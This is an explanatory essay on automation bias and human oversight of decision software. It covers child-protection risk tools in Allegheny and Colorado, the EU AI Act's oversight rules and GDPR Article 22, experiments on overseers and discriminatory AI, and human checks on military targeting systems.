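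Early research compared two ways of assessing risk. In a consensus-based system, experts agree on what workers should look at, and each worker then judges the overall risk herself. In an actuarial system, such as the SDM risk form, researchers choose items that were linked to later abuse or neglect in past cases and combine them into a score. *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services* (Baird, Wagner and colleagues, 2001) found that workers agreed more often when they used an actuarial system. *Relative Validity of Actuarial--and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems* (Baird and Wagner, 2000) found that an actuarial system was also better at predicting which families would have further problems.

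Later validation studies found the same pattern, but the tools' predictive accuracy is modest. Given one child who later suffers maltreatment and one who doesn't, actuarial tools rate the first as higher risk about 66% of the time on average, and consensus-based tools about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. Tools that guide a worker's own overall judgement did better than either, which is evidence against replacing judgement with a formula. However, consensus-based systems also leave the overall judgement to the worker, so the categories overlap.

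A formula may also predict less accurately in a new place. North Carolina adopted Minnesota's risk form in 2002, so it had to check whether the links found among Minnesota's families held among its own.

None of these comparisons shows whether the forms kept children safer. For that, workers have to use the form to decide.

### Forms that justify a decision already made

Gillingham and Humphreys (2009), in *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools*, observed how child-protection workers in Queensland, Australia, used four SDM tools when handling reports and investigations. The workers did not use them as the designers intended. In a separate paper on the risk form, Gillingham reports that workers saw it as "just another form to fill in" and didn't use it to help them decide, so it failed to direct services to the children who needed them most.

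If workers must complete a form but don't use it to decide, the form can only record or justify a decision they reached another way. Suppose a worker has visited a family and decided to close the case. Her manager requires a risk form, and she knows that a "yes" to one borderline question would put the family in the high-risk group, so she answers "no". The file now seems to show that a structured assessment led to her decision, although she had decided first.

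Checking the paperwork wouldn't reveal this, because the form and the decision would match in every file. The completion rate would also look excellent, as it did for surgical checklists in Ontario. An agency could learn more by asking workers to record a provisional decision before they open the form. If the form changed none of the next 200 decisions, it would add work without affecting what happened to families.

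Gillingham and Humphreys also found that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. A worker who has learned mainly to answer a form's questions may not notice when the form is wrong and its result should be overridden.

The Queensland research was an ethnographic study of workers' daily practice. It can show why a form had little influence, but not how many errors workers made or how many they would have made without the form. It also doesn't contradict Baird and Wagner, because a risk form can predict harm reasonably well and still do nothing for children if workers complete it after deciding.

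### When the screen showed the wrong score

It is harder for a worker to make a predictive tool's score fit a decision she has already made, because she doesn't supply the answers. But she may follow a score that is wrong. A fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers see whether workers did this.

After the county introduced the tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high, though most were right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. It examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

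| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct foster-care score 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct foster-care score 18 or more, with the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed 18 or more for foster care | 66% |
| Screen showed 18 or more for foster care by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed an overall score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed an overall score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

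The last two rows are the best evidence that workers resisted wrong scores. Workers saw similar scores for both groups but investigated about twice as many of the families whose scores were too low. Investigators also offered those families services in more than half of cases, compared with 15% for the others.

Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. When the screen wrongly showed a foster-care score of 18 or more, they investigated 57% of families. At lower scores, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as those with correct ones. This may be because they feared blame for dismissing a high score, just as judges may fear blame for rejecting a harsh recommendation.

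Some of the apparent skill may also come from how the researchers recalculated the scores. Records change as a case develops, for example when the agency decides that a different adult is responsible. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the family's original score could seem too low only because workers had investigated. The researchers thought these changes probably affected scores much less than the false zeros did.

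Workers investigated families with a correct foster-care score of 18 or more about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score therefore can't easily explain why investigations of these families rose from 58% to 71%. The tool's arrival may have made workers read the records more carefully, or something else may have changed that month, though the researchers found no other change in policy or in the kinds of calls.

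### Why workers could catch the errors

Workers knew what the caller had said, and they could open the records from which the software had calculated the score. If a false zero hid three earlier investigations of a family, a worker could still find them. In the vignette trials, by contrast, doctors could check the chatbot's advice only against a short description and their own knowledge.

The Allegheny workers also had experience reading these records from before the tool existed. The researchers weren't sure that later recruits would do as well. Recruits who have always had a score may never learn to judge a family's history without one. Gillingham and Humphreys had a similar fear about workers who relied on forms.

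It also mattered that workers could override the score. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a foster-care score of 18 or more, yet they dismissed about a third of those reports. Getting approval takes extra effort. Extra effort discouraged corrections in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but here workers still often overrode high scores.

The screen showed no reasons for the score. Reasons might have helped workers notice the fault, for example if the screen had listed "no earlier reports" for a family the worker knew well. But they might also have looked so complete that workers stopped opening the records.

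False zeros were probably easy to catch because workers could look up the correct information. Access to the records helps people correct false inputs like these, but it does much less to reveal a bad formula. If the model gave too much weight to a parent's past use of mental-health services, for example, a worker who opened the records would find that the parent had used them and would see nothing wrong.

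### A randomised trial in Colorado

The glitch study compared decisions with scores, so it couldn't show whether children were safer. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups. Workers could see predictive scores for families in only one group, and families who were reported again stayed in their original group.

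In this county, teams of about five people met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. One member read out the allegation before another, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do.

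Before the trial, workers had studied examples of when not to follow the score. For instance, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation whatever the score, while a child with a long history and a high score doesn't need one if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The score was optional, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where they could see it.

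Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report, so that they didn't have to rely on the agency's own view of its decisions. By contrast, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in their study of the Allegheny tool, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, judged decisions to investigate partly by whether the agency then took further action.

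| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, and admissions for injuries fell by 21%, but no single fall was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills therefore combined the six into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance but not a way of combining them. Most other combinations they tried gave similar results, though a simple count of separate visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.10).

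For 11% of the children in the group with scores, workers tried to look up the score but couldn't because of a software fault. Those children did no better than children in the other group, which suggests that the score made the difference. The trial offers encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the tool kept children safer. It found no significant effect on further reports or removals from home, although it was too small to detect even a sizeable change in removals.

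### Better choices without following the score

Workers with access to the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They investigated no more families overall, and no more high-scoring ones, but investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no score. The children whom teams chose not to investigate also had slightly fewer hospital visits afterwards, though that result is only borderline significant.

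Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this. When teams had the score, they mentioned siblings or custody more often and used more words about time and urgency, such as "new" and "prior", though each difference was only about four percentage points. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those the team discussed for at least 15 minutes.

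But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, simply reminded teams to consider the family's history. If so, an agency might get some of the benefit from a written prompt such as "What has changed since the last report?", which would cost far less than a predictive model, although the trial didn't test such a prompt.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had relied on the score alone and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They couldn't legally test this, so they had to guess how much a visit would have helped children whom workers had passed over, and they assumed that no child would have suffered from losing a visit. Even with that assumption, which favors the score, using the score alone did no better than workers who could see it. This is a reason not to automate the decision, but the difference wasn't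 statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that workers added anything.

Requiring workers to investigate the highest scores would probably have achieved little. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 when they could. Teams that could see the score had already found most of the children a compulsory rule was meant to protect.

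### Racial gaps

Without seeing the score, Colorado's teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than another low-scoring child. When they saw it, they investigated both at similar rates. But this result comes from a tiny sample. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in the comparison may have had as few as 23. Since an average report names more than two children and the team makes one decision for all of them, 23 children might represent only about ten decisions.

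The trial also seemed to narrow gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%. In the latest version of their paper, from February 2026, Grimon and Mills say that these reductions aren't statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions reported a highly significant result because of an error in how the statistical software ran the test. Allegheny County's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), cites an earlier version, so its report of a statistically significant reduction in hospital gaps is no longer reliable.

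According to the same summary, after Allegheny County introduced the tool, the gap between Black and white children narrowed by 32% for investigations and disappeared for removals within six months. Further reports and removals also became less common. But the evaluation compared 2015 and 2016 with October 2019 to March 2021, so the pandemic, an updated tool and other policy changes could all have contributed.

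To allow for this, the evaluators looked at serious abuse reports, which the county must investigate without using the tool. Further reports rose in that group, which suggests the fall elsewhere wasn't just part of a general decline. The comparison is still imperfect, because lockdowns may have affected reports of neglect and reports of violence differently.

### What families and civil-rights groups object to

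*Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a 2023 analysis of the Allegheny tool by the American Civil Liberties Union. The group found that the tool led to higher rates of investigation for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. The county's evidence of narrower gaps doesn't refute the first finding, because if the gap in investigations shrank by 32%, about two-thirds of it remained.

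Another objection is that the software may treat seeking help as a sign of danger, because a poor family that has asked the government for help leaves more records than a rich one that pays for private treatment. The researchers who studied the glitch found that workers were no more willing to override high scores for families in richer neighbourhoods. This is reassuring about the workers, but it doesn't show that the scores were fair. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimated that following the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers made without it.

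Families may also be unable to find out what counted against them. Colorado's designers published a list of everything the model could have used, but agreed with the county not to disclose which items it did use. A predictive score of 17 is much harder to dispute than a marked criterion on an SDM form, which a parent can contest by arguing, for example, that the children weren't alone that evening.

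Critics can also object that the tool predicts the agency's decisions rather than harm to the child. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years", but its technical accounts describe a prediction of removal from home. If the agency has removed children too readily from some families, the model will give similar families high scores. Hospital records from Colorado are partial evidence against this objection, because children with higher scores there later suffered more harm, and the pattern was similar across the main racial and income groups.

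Allegheny County replies that the tool supports its staff and doesn't replace their judgement. It also points to an independent ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. That argument depends on how strong the evidence of accuracy is and on workers remaining able to disagree with the score.

### Which tools agencies still use

The county still describes the Allegheny tool as in use, but the version with the glitch is not the current one. The county introduced version 2 in December 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that this version changed what the model predicts, the data it uses and the policy for high scores. The glitch study's results may therefore not apply to today's tool.

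Other agencies have adopted Colorado's tool since the trial. Los Angeles County's child-welfare department (DCFS) still requires workers to use SDM forms and has updated its policy to match recent changes to them. Some states have held back from predictive scores because of concern about bias, and Oregon dropped its AI tool in 2022. Oregon's hotline already had Evident Change's *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), a manual for an SDM form.

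## Laws and military rules that require a human check

Allegheny County chose to leave the final decision with its hotline workers. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon require many organisations to give a person similar power. It mandates human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, lending and public services, and identifies automation bias as a risk for overseers. A law can make an organisation appoint an overseer, but ensuring that the overseer checks the system's output is much harder.

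### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the software, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take, or do both. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are invented.

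| The overseer must be able to | Example: a recruiter whose software ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows it can misread career breaks, and notices if parents start to drop down the list |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She remembers that she may accept a ranking just because software produced it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80" is a probability or a position |
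| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can interview someone the software ranked last |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She can halt the automatic rejection emails |

The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't explicitly require them to reduce it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just add a notice to the instructions. They argue that Article 14 requires more, because it says oversight must be effective. A notice alone would probably achieve little, since the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still followed planted errors. A provider could do more through the interface, for instance with a reflection machine that questions the user.

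The provider also doesn't control many of the causes of automation bias. It can write an excellent warning, but the employer decides whether the recruiter reviews 40 applications a day or 400. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty to counter it, at least where they control the causes.

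Automation bias is the only cognitive bias mentioned in the Act, which has no similar warning about rejecting good advice. A cautious provider could therefore design software that constantly warns users its advice may be wrong. This would reduce over-reliance, but the employer and the applicants would lose out when recruiters rejected good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep people in charge.

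Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. It matters that the checks are separate. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 25, but if the second person simply agrees with the first, one in five still gets through. The requirement doesn't apply to police, border, migration or asylum uses where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

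None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026. According to CMS, a law firm, they will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national enforcement bodies running late. It leaves the five requirements in the table unchanged but softens a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

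### Proving that somebody failed to check

A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a large fine, but a regulator would first have to prove the breach. That may be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and the cause of a single bad decision is rarely clear. Even a statistical pattern across many decisions can be hard to interpret.

Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats hiring software as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the employer interviews three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the process fails the provider's test, but interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. With so few applicants, the gap could come from the software, the recruiter or the particular people who applied. The employer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law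 doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. To prove that the recruiter was biased towards the software, a regulator would need many decisions and a defensible view of what the right decisions were.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine training materials and records of how long each decision took. A log showing that a recruiter had approved 300 rankings at four seconds each would be strong evidence that she hadn't read the CVs, though it wouldn't prove that any ranking was wrong.

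They also want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research, so that what counts as a reasonable precaution changes with the evidence. Ideally, somebody would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require such expensive tests.

Some software may avoid these duties altogether. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person may rely too heavily on software that is only meant to support her. The exemption would then depend on the person's independent judgment, which automation bias undermines.

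### When a human signature isn't enough

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" or "refuse" after software scores each loan application. European data-protection authorities rejected this kind of token gesture in guidelines adopted in 2018. The employee's involvement must be meaningful, so she needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

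The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court's test was whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the score, even if an employee had the power to decide differently. Under that test, the score itself can count as an automated decision before anyone at the lender has seen the application.

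Article 14 mostly concerns what the overseer is able to do, while Article 22 concerns how the decision was made. A bank could give its staff clear information, a warning about bias and an override button, but its decisions would still be automated if the staff always followed the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 22.

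How often people agree with the software does not by itself show whether their involvement is meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example of a high agreement rate in its guidance on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

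That figure is consistent with either excellent oversight or none. Suppose, for illustration, that the system is wrong in 5% of cases. Officers who override exactly those cases correct every error, but officers who override a random 5% of cases reject, on average, 19 right assessments for every wrong one.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do that only if she meets four conditions. The cases in the table come from the EDPS guidance.

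| Condition | What it means | A case where it seems to have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what happens | Polish job-centre advisers could formally override software that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some managers discouraged or banned it |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case, the system and her options | Basque judges and police reportedly lacked the training to interpret risk scores for partner violence |
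| Self-control | She can pay attention and carry out her decision | The safety driver of a self-driving Uber was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Australian welfare staff processed automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume |

Real cases are harder to classify. The Uber driver may have lost concentration on a dull task, or she may have been unwilling to do it.

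A usable interface helps to meet the conditions in this definition, though it isn't a separate condition. For example, the overseer has the power to override a decision only if she can find the override button in time, and a confidence score adds to her knowledge only if she understands it.

The EDPS bases its list on this work, but it separates having the means to override the software from being free to use them, and it leaves out self-control. Freedom deserves the emphasis, because the Polish advisers had the means and still couldn't use them. But attention matters too. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. She could have full authority, good information and the best intentions, and still miss the emergency.

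The EDPS does address attention in its practical advice. It recommends planted tests like those at airports, and occasional prompts for overseers to re-examine what the system is doing. It also recommends enough time for each review, training that includes examples of the system's failures, regular outside audits and a workplace where nobody fears punishment for overriding the system. Where time allows, overseers could record their own judgement before they see the software's. A second person could review important decisions, preferably without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

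Some of this advice has uncertain support. Trials that made people answer before seeing the system's answer have had mixed results, and the EDPS itself warns that the explanations it recommends can increase over-reliance. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can also backfire, because an overseer who has to file a report after every override may accept output she would otherwise have rejected.

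An agency that handles thousands of decisions a day may want to review only a sample of them. The EDPS notes that a person whose case falls outside the sample gets no protection from the review, and that a reviewer may find an error only after the harm has occurred. If an agency wrongly stops 100 people's benefits and staff review a random tenth of cases, about ten of those people can expect a review. The agency would help more of them if it reviewed a larger share of the cases where the software was unsure, and used the errors it found to look for similar cases.

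The AI Act's requirements roughly match the conditions on power, knowledge and self-control, but Sterz and colleagues find little in it about intentions. That is a serious gap when the overseer's employer gains from careless review. Lawmakers can't easily require anyone to care, but they could use penalties or liability to change what the employer gains.

### Does a required human improve decisions?

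*Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post by Sele and Chugunova on the Oxford law faculty's blog, describes an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers matched the estimates so that the two sources gave almost identical advice, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

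Students who had to accept the estimate they received chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often. Sele and Chugunova conclude that oversight makes people more willing to use an algorithm.

But the students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust a badly wrong estimate than a nearly right one, and when they did adjust a bad one, they tended to change it by less. An overseer who is supposed to catch serious errors should do the opposite. Predictions made after the model's advice were less accurate than those made after human advice, but the difference wasn't significant, so the harm wasn't clearly specific to algorithms.

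In this experiment, greater use of the model couldn't improve accuracy, because the human estimates were just as good. It might do so where human advice is less accurate than the software. Suppose that the software is off by 10 points on average and human advice by 20, and that oversight raises the software's share of cases from 66% to 73%. The average error falls from 13.4 points to 12.7, but people's adjustments cancel that gain if they add more than about one point to the software's error.

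The students were also poorly placed to help because they had only a short profile, whereas the Allegheny workers could open a family's records. A rule that requires a human check but gives the checker no extra information puts her in a position more like the students'.

### Overseers and discriminatory software

The AI Act relies on human oversight not only for accuracy but also to protect people's rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a paper for the 2024 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would stop software from discriminating.

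The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In each of twelve rounds, they chose between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done the sums well or repaid generously in the game.

A third of the professionals decided alone, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

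The professionals followed the two AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant much more highly, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The advice still changed whom they chose. Professionals who worked alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. So even advice that people mostly ignore can lead them to discriminate if it consistently favours one group. The fair AI didn't reduce bias over nationality.

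Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. In their statistical results, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none, which suggests a simpler explanation than selective adherence.

Suppose one recruiter picks the man in 60% of pairs when she works alone, and another does so in 40%. An AI that always recommends the man raises these figures to 65% and 45%. The first recruiter agrees with the AI far more often, but its advice moved both recruiters by 5 percentage points. Selective adherence would mean that the advice moved the first recruiter more.

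*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports clearer evidence of selective adherence. In one experiment, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants.

The civil servants took part shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the participants more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can help, but a national scandal is a much stronger reminder than a notice in a manual, and the effect might fade. The experiments also showed no sign that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than an expert's. Selten and colleagues, cited by Gaudeul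 and colleagues, did find that front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

Gaudeul and colleagues also held interviews and workshops with 13 of their participants. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, the participants put the company first. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. The EDPS guidance reports this finding alongside the large experiment, but 13 volunteers are too few to show how common the attitude is. The attitude is plausible, though, and would be a problem for any law that requires an employee to protect applicants from her own employer's software. The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which a written rubric could provide.

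### The argument that oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that many rely on people for oversight they can't reliably provide. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that people and software together consistently decide better than either alone.

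Green argues that a useless reviewer can do harm, because her presence makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. A welfare agency could answer complaints about an inaccurate program by pointing out that an official reviews every case. When the program then cuts off someone's benefits by mistake, the agency can blame the official instead of the software or its own decision to buy it. In the bail studies, by contrast, judges could use a recommendation to deflect blame from themselves.

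Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan.

Sterz and colleagues reply that critics shouldn't dismiss human oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. A clear definition of effective oversight would allow the kind of test Green wants, so the two positions are closer than they look.

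Suppose an agency tests its reviewers on 200 past cases with known outcomes, and the software's recommendation is wrong in 40. The reviewers fix 10 of those errors but reject 12 of the 160 correct recommendations, so the total rises from 40 errors to 42. The agency could no longer claim that its reviewers made decisions more accurate, though it might still defend using them if the 10 errors they fixed were much more serious than the 12 they introduced.

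People may try harder when they know they are being tested, so the agency would do better to mix some fictional cases into ordinary work, as airports do with planted weapons. Many decisions also have no agreed right answer to test against. An auditor can check whether a benefits program added up someone's income correctly, but two reasonable officials may disagree about whether an applicant's hardship is exceptional.

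Human review may also have value apart from accuracy. Someone who has lost her benefits may want to explain herself to a person who can change the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. An agency could offer that through an appeal, without claiming that routine checks protect the people who don't appeal.

The EDPS also describes a proposal by Laux that starts from distrust of the overseers. Organisations would have to justify their use of automated decisions, rotate the people who oversee them, and share important decisions among several people. They would also test their oversight and publish the results, and people harmed by a decision could go to court. Publishing the results could help answer Green's objection, because outsiders could see whether the overseers caught any errors.

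### Military targeting

The AI Act doesn't cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, the directive doesn't cover systems that only give advice.

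That leaves out a case where automation bias is especially dangerous. Suppose software searches phone records and surveillance images and recommends a building as a target. An officer approves the strike, and a pilot carries it out with an ordinary bomb. People have made both decisions, so nobody has used an autonomous weapon. But if the officer accepts every recommendation, the software has in effect chosen the target. Under the SCHUFA test, a bank that accepted every software recommendation about loans would be making automated decisions.

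Research gives good reason to worry about hurried approvals. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper by Cummings on decision support in aviation and other fields where time is short. People tend to ignore evidence against a computer's answer, or fail to look for it, and time pressure can make this worse. However, much of what outsiders know about actual military targeting comes from journalists and anonymous sources.

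In April 2024, the news outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that the officers said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

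Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. If the officers' account is right, though, the check could hardly have worked. Being male is almost no evidence that someone is a militant, so an officer who checked only the target's sex would miss nearly every man the software had wrongly marked. More time would help only if the officer also had other evidence to examine. It would also slow approvals, since the 180 targets that one officer can approve in an hour at 20 seconds each would take 15 hours at five minutes each.

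Military researchers could use exercises to measure how well such checks work, by planting false targets among the recommendations and recording how many false targets and how many real ones the officers reject.

Many of the rules proposed for civilian oversight could also apply to targeting. The EDPS mentions weapon systems among the areas where a second reviewer could make decisions more reliable. For automated decisions in general, it also recommends that software alert a person and hand over control when conditions fall outside those it was designed for. Armed forces could add a minimum review time for planned strikes and require the officer to name evidence that didn't come from the software.

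These rules suit an attack that a commander can delay. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile can't wait for a second opinion, so most of the human judgement has to come earlier, when commanders decide where and when the defensive system may fire. An army that also skipped the check for planned strikes would need to explain why it couldn't wait five minutes for one.
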